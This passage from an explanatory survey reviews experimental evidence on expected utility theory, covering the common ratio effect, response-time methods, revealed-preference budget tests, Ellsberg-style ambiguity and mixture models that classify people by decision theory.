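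Echenique and Tserenjigmid argue that a test allowing for every kind of noise, including the kind in that imagined population, would detect almost no violations. They simulated 10,000 experiments with people who follow prospect theory, in which the weights people give to probabilities differ from the probabilities themselves. They chose the weights and prizes so that these people really preferred A and D. The strong test detected the violation in 9,727 experiments, while the test that allows for every kind of noise detected it in 3.

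### Asking for prices instead of choices

McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues (2024), in *Distinguishing Common Ratio Preferences from Common Ratio Effects Using Paired Valuation Tasks*, tried to avoid the problem by asking 900 online participants to value the gambles. Each participant first named the sure amount she would find exactly as good as B, and then the prize that would make C exactly as good as D. Under expected utility, the two amounts should be the same. If B is a chance p of winning $30, and the chances of winning in C and D are those in A and B multiplied by r, the first amount m satisfies u(m) = p × u($30). The second satisfies r × u(m) = r × p × u($30), which is the same equation once r cancels out. If her second amount is higher than her first, she has a common ratio preference, because for any prize between the two amounts she would choose A over B and D over C.

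The study used five values of p and three of r, and each participant faced only one r. The table gives the results from the appendix by McGranaghan and colleagues for the 298 people whose chances fell to a fifth of their original value. The last column is the change that prospect theory predicts when its parameters are fitted to the participants' first valuations.

| Chance of $30 in B | People whose amount rose | Stayed the same | Fell | Average change | Predicted change |
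|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 79 | 75 | 144 | −$1.55 | +$4.76 |
| 20% | 80 | 73 | 145 | −$1.29 | +$6.40 |
| 50% | 123 | 60 | 115 | +$0.04 | +$8.54 |
| 80% | 140 | 54 | 104 | +$1.00 | +$7.84 |
| 90% | 127 | 42 | 129 | −$1.47 | +$6.36 |

Across all fifteen combinations of p and r, the average change was between −$2.05 and +$1.00, while prospect theory predicted increases of $3.15 to $8.63. McGranaghan and colleagues concluded there was no systematic common ratio preference.

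Opposite violations of expected utility cancel out, so the average can be near zero even when some people violate the theory. In the middle row of the table, 123 people changed in one direction and 115 in the other, and the average moved by only four cents.

But we would also see about equal numbers of rises and falls if everyone obeyed the theory and gave slightly careless answers. If people really differ, the same people should keep changing in the same direction, and they do so only to a small extent. At each ratio, the correlation between a person's changes when the chance in B was 80% and when it was 90% was between 0.19 and 0.28, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Nearly all the correlations between other pairs of probabilities were 0.16 or lower. People whose valuations showed a common ratio preference were also more likely to choose A with D later in the experiment. So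 some of these differences between people are real, but many of the individual rises and falls are probably noise.

Noise can also change a person's average valuation even when her preferences obey the theory exactly. Suppose that her utility is the square root of the number of dollars, and that she really values B at $16, which has a utility of 4. If she misjudges that utility by 1 unit either way, she will say $9 or $25, which average $17. If the chances of winning then fall by half, the same error has twice the effect on her answer, because each unit of the prize's utility counts half as much. She will say $4 or $36, which average $20, so her average answer rises by $3.

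McGranaghan and colleagues discuss this bias themselves. In the usual case, where each extra dollar adds less utility, it makes a common ratio preference look stronger than it is, so it can't easily explain why they didn't find one. Echenique and Tserenjigmid prove more generally that any pair of average valuations is compatible with expected utility if we can choose how utility curves and how large the errors are in each task. We therefore can't tell from the averages alone whether the choices violate expected utility, although some of the cases their result covers require very strong risk aversion.

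Counting how many amounts rise and how many fall avoids the problem of curvature, because the amount given by the person in the example is as likely to rise as to fall. But this sign test relies on errors being symmetric across the two tasks, and Alós-Ferrer and colleagues doubt that they are. Since 1971, psychologists and economists have found that people often choose one gamble over another but put a higher price on the one they turned down. If pricing gambles introduces distortions that choosing between them does not, prices are not a neutral measure of people's preferences.

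### Using response times to separate preferences from noise

Alós-Ferrer and colleagues agree that the older experiments could not rule out noise. In their own experiment, 115 students at the University of Zurich each chose between 18 pairs of gambles eleven times, for a total of 198 choices per student, and the computer timed each choice. People usually decide faster when one option is clearly better for them, so a student who picks one gamble seven times slowly and the other four times very quickly has not clearly shown that she prefers the first.

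Their method turns this into an exact condition. For a student choosing between x and y, let p(x) be the share of the eleven choices that went to x, and F(x, t) the share of those choices that took no longer than t seconds. The method counts her as preferring x if

p(x)F(x, t) ≥ p(y)F(y, t) for every t, and strictly greater for some t

Suppose that, whatever time limit we set, a person chose x within it at least as often as y. Then every model in a very broad class that reproduces her choices and response times must give x the higher utility. The proof doesn't assume any particular utility function or distribution of errors. If the condition holds neither for x over y nor for y over x, no conclusion follows. One student chose the riskier gamble six times out of eleven, which an ordinary count would treat as a preference, but her response times did not support it.

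The method identified a preference in 89% of cases on average. In the three common ratio problems, 9%, 12% and 14% of students with identified preferences in both halves preferred the riskier option when the alternative was certain, and 61%, 65% and 52% preferred it when the chances of winning were lower. These figures imply that at least 52%, 54% and 37% of these students preferred A and D. Preferences for B and C were much rarer. The common consequence effect appeared in two of its three problems, where the share preferring the riskier option rose from 37% to 52% and from 34% to 53%. In the third, it fell from 33% to 31%.

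This is the best evidence in the dispute that individual people have preferences that expected utility cannot fit, because it does not rely on group totals. It still depends on the assumptions that errors average out to zero and that people decide faster when they have a stronger preference. Eleven choices are also few for estimating how a student's response times are distributed. A larger limitation is that the students saw only three common ratio problems, so the experiment can't show how widespread the effect is across other prizes and probabilities.

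### Does it depend on which gambles people face?

Echenique and Tserenjigmid applied the strong test to the choices that McGranaghan and colleagues had also collected, and found the common ratio effect in 10% of the experiments and the reverse in another 10%. They attributed the difference from the older experiments largely to the prizes and probabilities. Even someone who follows prospect theory will switch only if the two options in each pair are close enough in value. They calculated what one such person would choose under 3,645 combinations of prizes and probabilities, and she chose A with D in only 383. In all of these, the sure prize was within 20% of the gamble's average payment.

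The data collected by McGranaghan and colleagues show the same dependence. Some participants chose between a sure $8 (A) and an 80% chance of $30 (B), and then between a 20% chance of $8 (C) and a 16% chance of $30 (D). Most chose B and D, while 9% chose A with D and 13% chose B with C. When the sure prize was $20, 39% chose A with D and 15% chose B with C. When the sure prize was $4 and B was a 20% chance of $30, 8% chose A with D and 28% chose B with C. Fewer than 80 people faced each set of choices, but the differences in the last two cases are larger than chance would readily produce.

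In *Connecting Common Ratio and Common Consequence Preferences*, McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues (2026) tested both effects together in a larger experiment, with 2,102 participants and twenty combinations of p and r. One set had three choices: a sure $27 or a 90% chance of $35; a sure $27 or a gamble with a 90% chance of $27 and a 9% chance of $35; and a 10% chance of $27 or a 9% chance of $35. The first and third choices test for the common ratio effect, and the second and third for the common consequence effect. The first and second test whether people like mixtures, since the second gamble is a 90% chance of getting the sure prize and a 10% chance of playing the first gamble. Under expected utility, someone who prefers the sure prize to the first gamble must also prefer it to the second.

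Near the classic prizes and probabilities, both effects appeared in the expected direction, this time in valuations as well as in choices. The common ratio effect grew as r fell and disappeared at the two highest values of r. Across much of the rest of the range, McGranaghan and colleagues found a modest common ratio effect, a pronounced reverse common consequence effect and a liking for mixtures. This combination contradicts expected utility, as well as prospect theory and the other leading alternatives. To explain it, they propose a new model in which people trade off the total chance of winning something against how much they expect to win. Berman, O'Donoghue and Sprenger (2026), in *Expanding Common-Ratio and Common-Consequence Comparisons*, have since registered a plan for another experiment with a wider set of gambles.

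The 2026 results remove much of the disagreement. Both the Zurich group and McGranaghan's group find a common ratio effect near the classic problem, and neither result supports the claim that it occurs in all common ratio problems. Researchers still disagree about how much of the older evidence was noise, and whether choices or valuations are the better guide to people's preferences. Noise alone is no longer a plausible defence of expected utility as an accurate description of everyone, because at least some people have settled preferences for A and D.

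The argument from heterogeneity also requires that some people prefer B and C. Such people were rare in the Zurich experiment. In the 2024 study they were more common when the chance of winning was low, so the direction of the violation may depend on the gamble as well as on the person. One theory could still describe everyone if they all switched direction at the same point, but people in the 2026 experiment varied more than that. Each person could show each of the three effects, its reverse or neither, which gives 27 possible patterns, and the most common pattern accounted for only 15% of observations. Some of this variety is noise. McGranaghan and colleagues estimated how much from valuations that participants gave more than once, and they attribute about half of the variation in valuations to real differences in preference.

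## How close does each person come to expected utility?

Experiments on Allais's problems test one axiom, independence, using gambles chosen to expose violations of it. They usually assume that each person ranks gambles consistently and never picks a dominated one. Other experiments test all the axioms together for each person, without assuming a formula for utility, so they come closer to testing whether some set of utilities fits all of that person's choices.

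In these experiments, the participant spends a budget instead of choosing between two gambles. Suppose a coin toss will decide what she earns, and she can buy tokens that pay only on heads and tokens that pay only on tails. If she buys 2 heads tokens and 4 tails tokens, written (2, 4), she gets 2 if the coin lands heads and 4 if tails. The prices change from round to round, so her purchases could conflict many times over 25 or 50 rounds.

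### Finding conflicts between purchases

Suppose that heads tokens cost 1 and tails tokens cost 2, and she buys (2, 4) for 10. In another round the prices are swapped, and she buys (4, 2), again for 10. In each round, the other bundle would have cost only 8. So in the first round she could have bought (4, 2) and had 2 left over. If she prefers more money to less, she must strictly prefer (2, 4). By the same reasoning, the other round shows that she strictly prefers (4, 2), so no utility function fits both purchases.

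The generalised axiom of revealed preference (GARP) rules out this kind of conflict across any number of purchases. Buying a bundle reveals that the buyer likes it at least as much as anything else she could have afforded. Suppose one purchase reveals that she likes A at least as much as B, and another that she likes B at least as much as C. She violates GARP if she also bought C in a round when A would have cost less.

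In 1967 the economist Sydney Afriat proved that a set of purchases satisfies GARP if and only if some continuous, increasing utility function fits all of them. Echenique (2019), in *New Developments in Revealed Preference Theory*, gives an equivalent condition that a computer can check. For every purchase k there must be a number Vₖ and a positive number λₖ such that, for every pair of purchases j and k,

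Vⱼ ≤ Vₖ + λₖ × (cost of bundle j in round k − cost of bundle k in round k)

We can think of V as the utility of a bundle and λ as the utility of a little more money in that round. In the example the difference in cost is 8 − 10 = −2 both times, so

V₁ ≤ V₂ − 2λ₂ and V₂ ≤ V₁ − 2λ₁

Adding these gives 0 ≤ −2(λ₁ + λ₂), which is impossible when both λs are positive.

Few people get through 50 rounds without a conflict, so it is more useful to know how serious the conflicts are. Afriat also proposed the critical cost-efficiency index (CCEI), which measures how far we would have to shrink every budget to remove them. If we cut both budgets in the example from 10 to 8, neither purchase shows that she turned down something cheaper, so she could be indifferent between the two bundles. The conflict remains with any budget above 8, so her CCEI is 8/10 = 0.8. Economists interpret this as wasting up to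 20% of her budget. Someone whose purchases never conflict scores 1.

### From any utility function to expected utility

A person can have a CCEI of 1 and still violate expected utility theory. Suppose the woman had made only her first purchase, (2, 4) at prices 1 and 2. Her CCEI would be 1, because a single purchase can't conflict with another, and this one could reflect a preference for winning on tails. But heads and tails are equally likely, so (4, 2) would have given her the same chances of the same prizes for 8 instead of 10. She could have spent the other 2 on more tokens of both kinds, so her purchase is stochastically dominated. If we accept only utility functions that respect stochastic dominance, her score drops to 0.8.

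If we also require expected utility, her score stays at 0.8, because if her utility is the logarithm of the number of tokens, (2, 4) is as good as anything she could have bought for 8. Apart from the waste, expected utility therefore fits her as well as any other theory that respects dominance.

Other people lose points only at the last step. Suppose there are three equally likely states, with a separate token for each.

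| Round | Prices | She buys | Cost | She turns down | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2, 3, 5 | (5, 1, 0) | 13 | (3, 2, 0) | 12 |
| 2 | 2, 6, 1 | (3, 2, 8) | 26 | (5, 1, 8) | 24 |

Within each round, the two bundles pay the same in the third state, so under expected utility that state can't affect her choice. Her choice in round 1 then requires u(5) + u(1) to exceed u(3) + u(2), and her choice in round 2 requires the opposite. Her purchases satisfy GARP and neither is dominated, so she scores 1 on the first two tests. Her score for expected utility is at most 12/13, or about 0.92, because both conflicts remain until the budgets shrink by a thirteenth.

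### Risk with known odds

*Ever since Allais* (Dembo, Kariv and colleagues, 2026) used these three tests to compare violations of independence with violations of the more basic axioms of ordering and monotonicity. Ordering means completeness and transitivity, and monotonicity means never choosing a dominated gamble. For the vast majority of participants, violations of independence were small compared with violations of ordering or monotonicity.

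The participants were 168 undergraduates at Berkeley and UCLA. In each of 50 rounds, they divided a budget among three accounts by clicking on a graph. Each account paid out in one of three equally likely states, and a computer drew new prices at random for each student in each round. One randomly chosen round determined what the student earned. The table gives the results Dembo and colleagues report.

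| What the purchases must fit | Median score | Students scoring 1 | Students above 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some increasing utility function | 0.968 | 16.1% | 63.1% |
| One that also respects dominance | 0.898 | 0% | 28.0% |
| Expected utility | 0.874 | 0% | 16.1% |

The gap between 1 and a student's dominance score measures her departures from ordering and monotonicity. The gap between her dominance score and her expected utility score measures the additional departure when independence is also required. The first gap was larger than the second for 143 of the 168 students (85.1%), and at least twice as large for 125 of them. For 65 students, the two scores were equal. Dembo and colleagues repeated the comparison on 1,000 random halves of each student's purchases, and the first gap was significantly larger for 84.5% of students. The proportion was 88.9% among 956 people in similar experiments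 with two states.

This doesn't prove that the students obey independence. Shrinking a budget far enough to excuse a dominated purchase may also remove a conflict with independence, and then only the dominance score will show a loss. Dembo and colleagues accept that a student with a low dominance score may also be violating independence. But they also simulated people who chose at random, with the same dominance scores as the students. The students came closer to expected utility than the simulated people did, so they weren't just choosing at random among options that aren't dominated.

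Expected utility roughly fits three students who chose very differently. One bought nearly equal amounts for all three states whatever the prices, as an extremely risk-averse person would. Another put everything into the cheapest account, which is best for someone whose utility equals the number of tokens. A third spent the same sum on each account, which is best for someone with logarithmic utility. A fourth student bought equal amounts for two of the three states over a wide range of prices, which fits some rival theories but not expected utility. A fifth often bought more of the more expensive tokens, which fits neither expected utility nor those rivals. Most students' purchases were harder to interpret than these.

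### Why this is also a problem for the rivals

Economists developed most of the rivals of expected utility to explain Allais's choices, so they weakened independence and kept ordering and monotonicity. Rank-dependent utility, which gives outcomes weights that depend on their rank, keeps both, as do the 1992 version of prospect theory and Buchak's risk-weighted theory. No theory of this kind can give a student a higher score than her dominance score. So even if we picked the best of these theories for each student, the share scoring above 0.95 would rise from 16.1% to at most 28.0%. The other 72% score no higher than 0.95 on any of them.

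Regret theory and some related models drop transitivity instead. They allow someone to prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, so they could explain a cycle of three purchases in which no two conflict directly. But every student who violated GARP made at least one pair of purchases that conflict directly, like (2, 4) and (4, 2) above. No complete set of preferences allows such a pair, whether or not the preferences are transitive. With only two accounts, every cycle contains such a pair, so testing these theories separately required an experiment with three accounts.

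We might still explain the conflicts as slips and keep one of these theories as an account of what people are trying to do. The students' scores are consistent with this, but they give little reason to prefer a rival to expected utility, because the rivals also fail to explain most of what expected utility fails to explain. Dembo and colleagues suggest looking instead at models in which preferences shift with the budget, or in which people consider only some of their options.

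These results are compatible with the evidence that some people really have the preferences in the common ratio effect. Every state in the budget experiment had a probability of one third, so it didn't test how the students would treat a 1% chance. Dembo and colleagues note that Allais's pattern is most likely to appear when probabilities are small or prizes are large and hypothetical. So the same person could come close to expected utility when dividing a budget but violate independence when offered a million for certain.

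### When the odds are unknown

In 1961 Daniel Ellsberg described a problem in which people know only some of the odds. An urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Someone bets on the color of a ball drawn from the urn. She first chooses between red and black, then between "red or yellow" and "black or yellow." In each choice, both bets offer the same prize. Many people choose red first and then "black or yellow."

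If such a person has fixed beliefs about the urn, her first choice means she thinks red is more likely than black. Yellow wins under both options in the second case, so her second choice means she thinks black is more likely than red. No probabilities fit both choices, whatever her utility for the prize. The usual explanation is that she dislikes ambiguity, that is, not knowing the probabilities. She knows that red has a one-third chance and "black or yellow" a two-thirds chance, but she doesn't know the chances for the other two options.

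Dembo, Kariv and colleagues (2026), in *Ever since Ellsberg*, looked for this behaviour in the purchases of 154 people, using data that David Ahn and others collected for a 2014 study. The experiment was the same as the one with known odds, except that participants knew the probability of only one of the three states, which was one third. They did not know how the remaining two thirds was split between the other two.

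Purchases can show the same pattern as bets on the urn. Suppose that tokens cost 2 and 4 for the two unknown states and 3 for the known state, and someone buys 5, 4 and 6 of them, respectively. She buys more for the known state than for the cheaper unknown state, so if she has fixed beliefs and never picks a dominated gamble, she must think that the cheaper state has a probability below one third. In another round, the two unknown states swap prices, and she swaps her purchases too. By the same reasoning, she must think that the other unknown state also has a probability below one third. She can't believe both, because the two probabilities must add up to two thirds. Her purchases still satisfy GARP, because each bundle would have cost 46 in the other round, when she had only 44 to spend.

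Of the 154 participants, 20 (13.0%) fit some utility function perfectly, and none fit expected utility perfectly. The distributions of both scores did not differ significantly from those in the experiment with known odds. Hiding the odds therefore did not make people noticeably less consistent, but it left more behavior for alternatives to expected utility to explain.

Dembo and colleagues tested one of these rivals directly. It gives a purchase the value

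U = ⅔α·u(worse) + ⅓·u(known) + ⅔(1 − α)·u(better)

Here "known" is the payment in the state with known odds, and "worse" and "better" are the lower and higher payments in the two unknown states. If α is ½, the formula is expected utility with a probability of one third for each state. A person with a higher α gives more weight to the worse payment. Suppose α is 0.6 and the prize in Ellsberg's problem has a utility of 1. Then red is worth 0.33 and black 0.27, while "red or yellow" is worth 0.60 and "black or yellow" 0.67. So this person makes both of Ellsberg's choices.

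This ambiguity model fit 66 people (42.9%) better than a model in which people treat the three states as equally likely and respect ordering and dominance. The second model fit 69 people (44.8%) better, and the two models tied for the other 19 (12.3%). The 69 people do not necessarily maximise expected utility, because the second model does not require independence.

Three people from the experiment illustrate these percentages. The column for all ambiguity models gives the highest score possible for any ambiguity model that treats the two unknown states alike and respects dominance.

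| What the person bought | Any utility function | All ambiguity models | The model above | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens costing the same total for each state | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.993 | 0.991 |
| Nearly equal numbers of tokens for the two unknown states | 0.943 | 0.928 | 0.852 | 0.660 |
| Often equal numbers for two states, including pairs with the known state | 0.934 | 0.848 | 0.848 | 0.750 |

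The second person chose so that it hardly mattered which of the unknown states occurred. Expected utility describes her choices badly, and the ambiguity model describes them much better. For the first person, the ambiguity model explains almost nothing that expected utility doesn't already explain.

Only 28.6% of participants scored above 0.9 for expected utility, compared with 50.0% under whichever of the two models fit each person better. Both models include expected utility as a special case, so neither could fit worse than it, and some of the gains are tiny. The gain was more than 0.05, equivalent to over 5% of a person's budget, for 44 of the 154 people.

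Dembo and colleagues warn that people differ too much for any single model, including expected utility, to describe everyone's choices under uncertainty. Consistent with this, Yoram Halevy asked people in a 2007 experiment to value bets on four urns with different kinds of uncertainty, and found some who matched each of the theories he considered. In 2014, Ahn and colleagues estimated how strongly each person disliked ambiguity. They couldn't reject expected utility for a majority, but many of the others were averse to ambiguity and some sought it out. Dembo and colleagues caution that assigning a model to each person, as both studies did, can confuse a person's attitude to ambiguity with failures of the more basic axioms. In the ambiguity model that Dembo and colleagues tested, the best value of α was just above ½ for the typical person and below 0.65 for nearly everyone, which suggests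 that most people dislike ambiguity only mildly.

One theory could still cover both groups, because the broad class of ambiguity models includes the fixed-distribution model. Under that class, 68.2% of participants score above 0.9. But the class requires only that people rank options consistently, treat the two unknown states alike and respect dominance. As with Buchak's theory, the better fit makes a person's next choice harder to predict.

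### How high a score is high enough?

There is no natural threshold for being close to expected utility. In the experiment with unknown odds, 14.3% of participants scored above 0.95 for expected utility, 28.6% above 0.9 and 53.9% above 0.85, so whether most of them count as close depends on the threshold. The score also depends on how many purchases it covers. In the experiment with known odds, the average was 0.852 over all 50 rounds but 0.888 over random halves of them, because fewer purchases leave fewer chances for conflict. One careless purchase can also lower a person's overall score.

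To see how easily people could score high without following expected utility, Dembo and colleagues simulated people who always respected dominance but otherwise chose at random. Just over 20% of them scored above 0.9 for expected utility with three states, compared with more than 80% with two states. A score above 0.9 is therefore weak evidence for expected utility with two states and much better evidence with three.

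Echenique, Imai and Saito (2021), in *Approximate Expected Utility Rationalization*, object that shrinking budgets is the wrong way to measure distance from expected utility. When two states are equally likely, a risk-averse person who maximises expected utility and buys some tokens for each will choose amounts x₁ and x₂ such that

u′(x₁)/u′(x₂) = p₁/p₂

where u′ is the utility of a little more money and p₁ and p₂ are the prices. She gets less from each extra token as she buys more, so she must buy fewer of the dearer kind. This condition depends on the ratio of the prices and not on the size of the budget, so Echenique and colleagues measure how much the price ratios would have to change for a person's purchases to fit.

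They applied this measure to three large general-population panels, one Dutch and two American. Each person made 25 purchases with two equally likely states. Of 3,724 people, five made choices that fit expected utility with risk aversion exactly. For the median person in each panel, the price ratio in at least one round would have to change by a factor of between three and four for the choices to fit the theory. Many people with a CCEI of 1 were just as far from expected utility as everyone else.

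The two kinds of measure give different results for some people. One person in an American panel always bought nearly equal amounts for both states but tended to buy slightly more of the more expensive token. Her mistakes cost her almost nothing, so she scored 1 for expected utility on the budget measure, which shrinks people's budgets. She was far from the theory by the price measure because she responded to prices in the wrong direction. Two other people were close by the price measure but far by the budget measure. Measuring wasted money makes sense if we want to know how much people lose by violating the theory, but small mistakes like hers matter more for predicting how people will respond to a change in prices.

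The panels also suggest that testing students favours expected utility. In all three, people who were younger, had higher cognitive ability or had a job came closer to the theory by the price measure. More educated people were significantly closer only in the Dutch panel. In one American panel, the median score for expected utility was 0.73 when the test shrank budgets. Among the students who knew the odds, the median was 0.91 over the same number of purchases, even though their test, with three states, was harder. The two experiments used different budgets, which may explain part of the gap.

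## Do people differ in their tastes or in the way they decide?

The scores in the budget experiments measure how far each person's choices are from expected utility, but not whether the people far from it depart in the same way.

Economists speak of heterogeneity of parameters when people follow the same theory with different parameter values, such as different degrees of risk aversion, and of heterogeneity of theories when theories of different form best describe different people. The earlier choices between $45 and $100 can illustrate both. Option A is $45 for certain, B is a 50% chance of $100, C is a 20% chance of $45, and D is a 10% chance of $100.

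| Person | How the person values a gamble | A or B? | C or D? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ines | Average payment | B (50 against 45) | D (10 against 9) |
| Joe | Average square root of the payment | A (6.7 against 5) | C (1.34 against 1) |
| Kate | Average payment, but treating 50% as 40% | A (45 against 40) | D (10 against 9) |
| Leo | Average payment minus 0.09 × standard deviation | B (45.5 against 45) | C (7.4 against 7.3) |

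Ines and Joe both maximise expected utility and differ only in their utility for money. Kate and Leo make choices that don't maximise expected utility, whatever utilities we assign to the outcomes.

Whether two people differ in parameters or in theory depends on how broad a theory we start with. In Buchak's risk-weighted theory, Kate differs from Ines only in her parameters, because Ines also has weights, which equal the probabilities. Leo doesn't fit this theory, because it never allows someone to turn down a free ticket with one chance in 200 of winning $100. His rule values that ticket at about minus 13 cents, so he would turn it down. A still broader theory could cover Leo, but it would have to permit refusing free tickets.

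### Fitting theories to one person at a time

An economist with enough answers from one person can fit each theory to that person alone. Hey and Orme (1994), in *Investigating Generalizations of Expected Utility Theory Using Experimental Data*, gave 80 people the same 100 choices between pairs of gambles on two occasions. They fitted 11 formulas for valuing gambles to each person's 200 answers and tested whether the more general formulas improved the fit by more than chance would. For many people, they could not show that several of the more general formulas were better.

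Later economists have drawn different lessons from Hey and Orme's study. Harrison and Rutström (2009), in *Expected utility theory and prospect theory*, cite it as evidence that expected utility does an excellent job compared with its rivals. They note that Hey and Orme used a wide range of prizes and probabilities and avoided pairs designed to produce violations of the theory. Santos-Pinto, Bruhin and colleagues (2014), in *Detecting Heterogeneous Risk Attitudes with Mixed Gambles*, list it among the studies in which some people behave in line with expected utility but most do not. Both readings can be right, because a rival theory can fit someone's choices better by a small but statistically reliable amount.

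### How a mixture model sorts people

Researchers can rarely ask each person 200 questions. A finite mixture model needs fewer per person because it pools everyone's answers. It assumes that the population contains a small number of types, such as people who follow expected utility theory and people who follow prospect theory, and estimates how common each type is. Researchers don't need to know in advance which type each person belongs to.

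Each theory, combined with a model of noise like the logistic one above, gives the probability that a person takes each option. Multiplying the probabilities of all the options she actually took gives the likelihood of her choices under that theory. If f(EU) is this likelihood under expected utility, f(PT) the likelihood under prospect theory, and π the share of expected utility types in the population, the likelihood of her choices overall is

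L = π × f(EU) + (1 − π) × f(PT)

The economist chooses π and the parameters of both theories to maximize the product of L over all participants. Santos-Pinto and colleagues do this by alternating between two steps. Starting from a first guess at the parameters, they calculate how likely each person is to belong to each type. They then re-estimate each theory's parameters, weighting each person by her probability of belonging to that theory's type, and repeat both steps.

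When the estimates are final, Bayes' rule gives the probability that a particular person is an expected utility type:

P(EU type) = π × f(EU) / L

Take a woman who made 30 choices, in a population with 20% expected utility types and 80% prospect theory types. Her choices have a likelihood of 0.002 under expected utility and 0.0004 under prospect theory. Both numbers are small because they are products of 30 probabilities, equivalent to about 81% per choice under expected utility and 77% under prospect theory. The probability that she is an expected utility type is

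0.2 × 0.002 / (0.2 × 0.002 + 0.8 × 0.0004) = 0.0004 / 0.00072 = 56%

Expected utility fits her choices five times as well, but her probability of belonging to that type is only 56% because the type is rare. If half the population belonged to it, the same choices would give a probability of 83%. In the original population, another 30 choices that together favoured expected utility by the same factor would raise her probability to 86%, and 30 more would raise it to 97%. Small differences in fit can therefore add up to a confident classification if they consistently favour the same type.

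### What the mixture models found

Bruhin, Fehr-Duda and Epper (2010), in *Risk and Rationality*, applied a mixture model to two Swiss data sets and one Chinese data set, all with real gains and losses. In all three, roughly 80% of people weighted probabilities as prospect theory describes, though to varying degrees. The other 20% weighted outcomes nearly in proportion to their probabilities and, like Ines, came close to maximising the average payment. The model assigned people to one of the two types with probabilities close to 1. Conte, Hey and Moffatt (2011) likewise found that about 20% of people were expected utility types.

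Santos-Pinto and colleagues found a much larger share. They asked 109 students in Zurich to accept or reject 30 gambles. Ten had a 10% chance of a large loss and a 90% chance of a small gain, ten had even chances of gain and loss, and ten had a 10% chance of a large gain and a 90% chance of a small loss. In each group, the average payoff was positive for five gambles, zero for one and negative for four. Someone who cared only about the average would accept five or six from each.

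On average, the students accepted 3.7 of the gambles with a small chance of a large loss, 5.3 of the even ones and 6.9 of those with a small chance of a large gain. They behaved as if small probabilities were larger than they are. But the mixture model classified 52 or 53 of the 109 students as expected utility types, and nearly every student's probability of being that type was close to 0 or 1. The split was almost the same whether the model used prospect theory or a rival, salience theory, for the remaining students. In salience theory, people give extra weight to the payoffs that stand out most. The averages alone would have suggested that expected utility described students in general poorly.

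Harrison and Rutström analyzed 9,311 choices by 158 students at the University of Central Florida. Some students chose between gambles with prizes of $0 to $15. Others received $15 first and then chose between gambles with losses of $0 to $15, so their possible totals were the same. A third group faced both gains and losses. In the version of expected utility they fitted, only the totals matter, so describing prizes as losses should make no difference. Prospect theory treats gains and losses separately. The estimated share for expected utility was 55%, with a 95% confidence interval of 41% to 69%.

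However, the 55% estimate is a share of choices, not of people. Harrison and Rutström apply the mixture formula to each choice separately to allow for someone who follows expected utility in some choices and prospect theory in others. Their estimate could mean that 55% of students always follow expected utility, or that every student follows it 55% of the time. Only in the first case would students differ in how they decide.

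They also show that fitting one theory to everybody can give misleading estimates. Their loss aversion parameter multiplies the value of losses, so a value of 1 means no extra weight. They estimated it at 1.4 when they fitted prospect theory to all the choices and at 5.8, though imprecisely, when the theory had to account for only some of them. The estimated probability weighting also became stronger. The first fit had understated both effects because it included choices that expected utility explained well.

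### Why do the shares differ?

| Study | What people chose between | What the model sorts | Share for expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bruhin and colleagues | A sure amount and a two-outcome gamble, with only gains or only losses | People | About 20% |
| Conte and colleagues | Two three-outcome gambles, with only gains | People | About 20% |
| Santos-Pinto and colleagues | Accepting or rejecting a gamble with one gain and one loss | People | About 50% |
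| Harrison and Rutström | Two gambles with gains, losses or both | Choices | 55% |

The 55% is not comparable with the other figures, since it counts choices. Santos-Pinto and colleagues suggest that their own share is higher than 20% because accepting or rejecting a simple gamble is easier than the tasks in the other two studies. If this plausible explanation is right, the same person could be an expected utility type in an easy task and a prospect theory type in a hard one. But the studies also differ in their prizes, probabilities and statistical models, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of difficulty.

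Drichoutis and Lusk found that conclusions about people's preferences also differ drastically depending on how errors are modelled. They combined each of three common error models with expected utility, with a theory that weights probabilities, and with a mixture of the two.

A mixture model can also misclassify a difference in tastes as a difference in theory. In Santos-Pinto and colleagues' model, all expected utility types share one utility function, so Ines and Joe could not both fit it well, although both obey the theory exactly. Someone with unusual tastes is assigned to whichever type fits her best, which may be the wrong one. Conte and colleagues try to avoid this by letting people differ in their parameters as well as in their theories.

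Santos-Pinto and colleagues found that their two-type models did better than single-type models, even after a penalty for extra parameters and for people whom the model could not clearly assign to either type. But the single-type models gave everyone the same parameters, so the comparison shows that the students differed without showing whether they fell into two separate groups or were spread out along a scale.

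People who don't fit expected utility also differ from study to study. Santos-Pinto and colleagues found no loss aversion among such people, whereas Harrison and Rutström estimated very strong loss aversion in the choices that prospect theory explained. The parameters of a single replacement for expected utility would have to vary a great deal to cover both findings.

### Is a different theory best for everybody?

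Fitting a mixture of two theories can't show that some people follow a third. *To each their own theory* (Peterson, Mancoridis and Griffiths, 2023) compared 23 models on about 300 people recruited online. The models included expected value, expected utility, prospect theory, and theories in which people try to avoid regret or disappointment. Some, like Leo's rule, subtract a penalty for variability. Others are rules of thumb, such as taking the gamble whose worst outcome is better, or the one whose best outcome is better.

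Each participant made 300 choices, facing 60 pairs of gambles five times each. After each choice, they saw what the gamble had paid. Peterson and colleagues fitted every model to some of a person's choices and tested it on the rest. This protects against models that fit only because they are flexible, since a model that has matched chance features of some choices will predict the others badly. The researchers measured error as the squared difference between the predicted probability and the actual choice. A model that gave an option an 80% probability had an error of 0.04 if the person chose it and 0.64 otherwise.

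Most models were best for at least one person, but none was best for everyone. The number of people for whom a model was best ranged from fewer than 10 to almost 60. Prospect theory, regret theory and a flexible extension of prospect theory called the Mixture of Theories were best for the most people, while the rules of thumb did worst.

Different models might have been best for different people because those people faced different problems. If regret theory happens to predict certain gambles well, it will be the best model for whoever receives those gambles. To test this, Peterson and colleagues took the 1,000 pairs of participants with the most problems in common and found that the same model was best for both people in 11.5% of pairs. Some pairs would match by chance. If three models were best for 50%, 30% and 20% of people, two people picked at random would have the same best model with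 probability 0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2² = 38%. The same calculation with the actual shares gives 11.1%, so sharing problems made almost no difference.

This check could have missed a moderate effect of the problems, because no pair of people shared more than 25 of their 60 problems. It also doesn't show that the differences between people are real, because two people would still agree about 11.1% of the time if chance alone determined which model fit each person best.

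Some of the models could easily have come first by luck. If all 23 were equally good for everyone, each would still come first for about 13 of the 300 people. A model that comes first for almost 60 does better than chance, but this could be because it is better for people in general. A model that comes first for eight may not describe how any of those eight decide. Each person's 300 choices also covered only 60 different problems, which is not much for telling 23 models apart.

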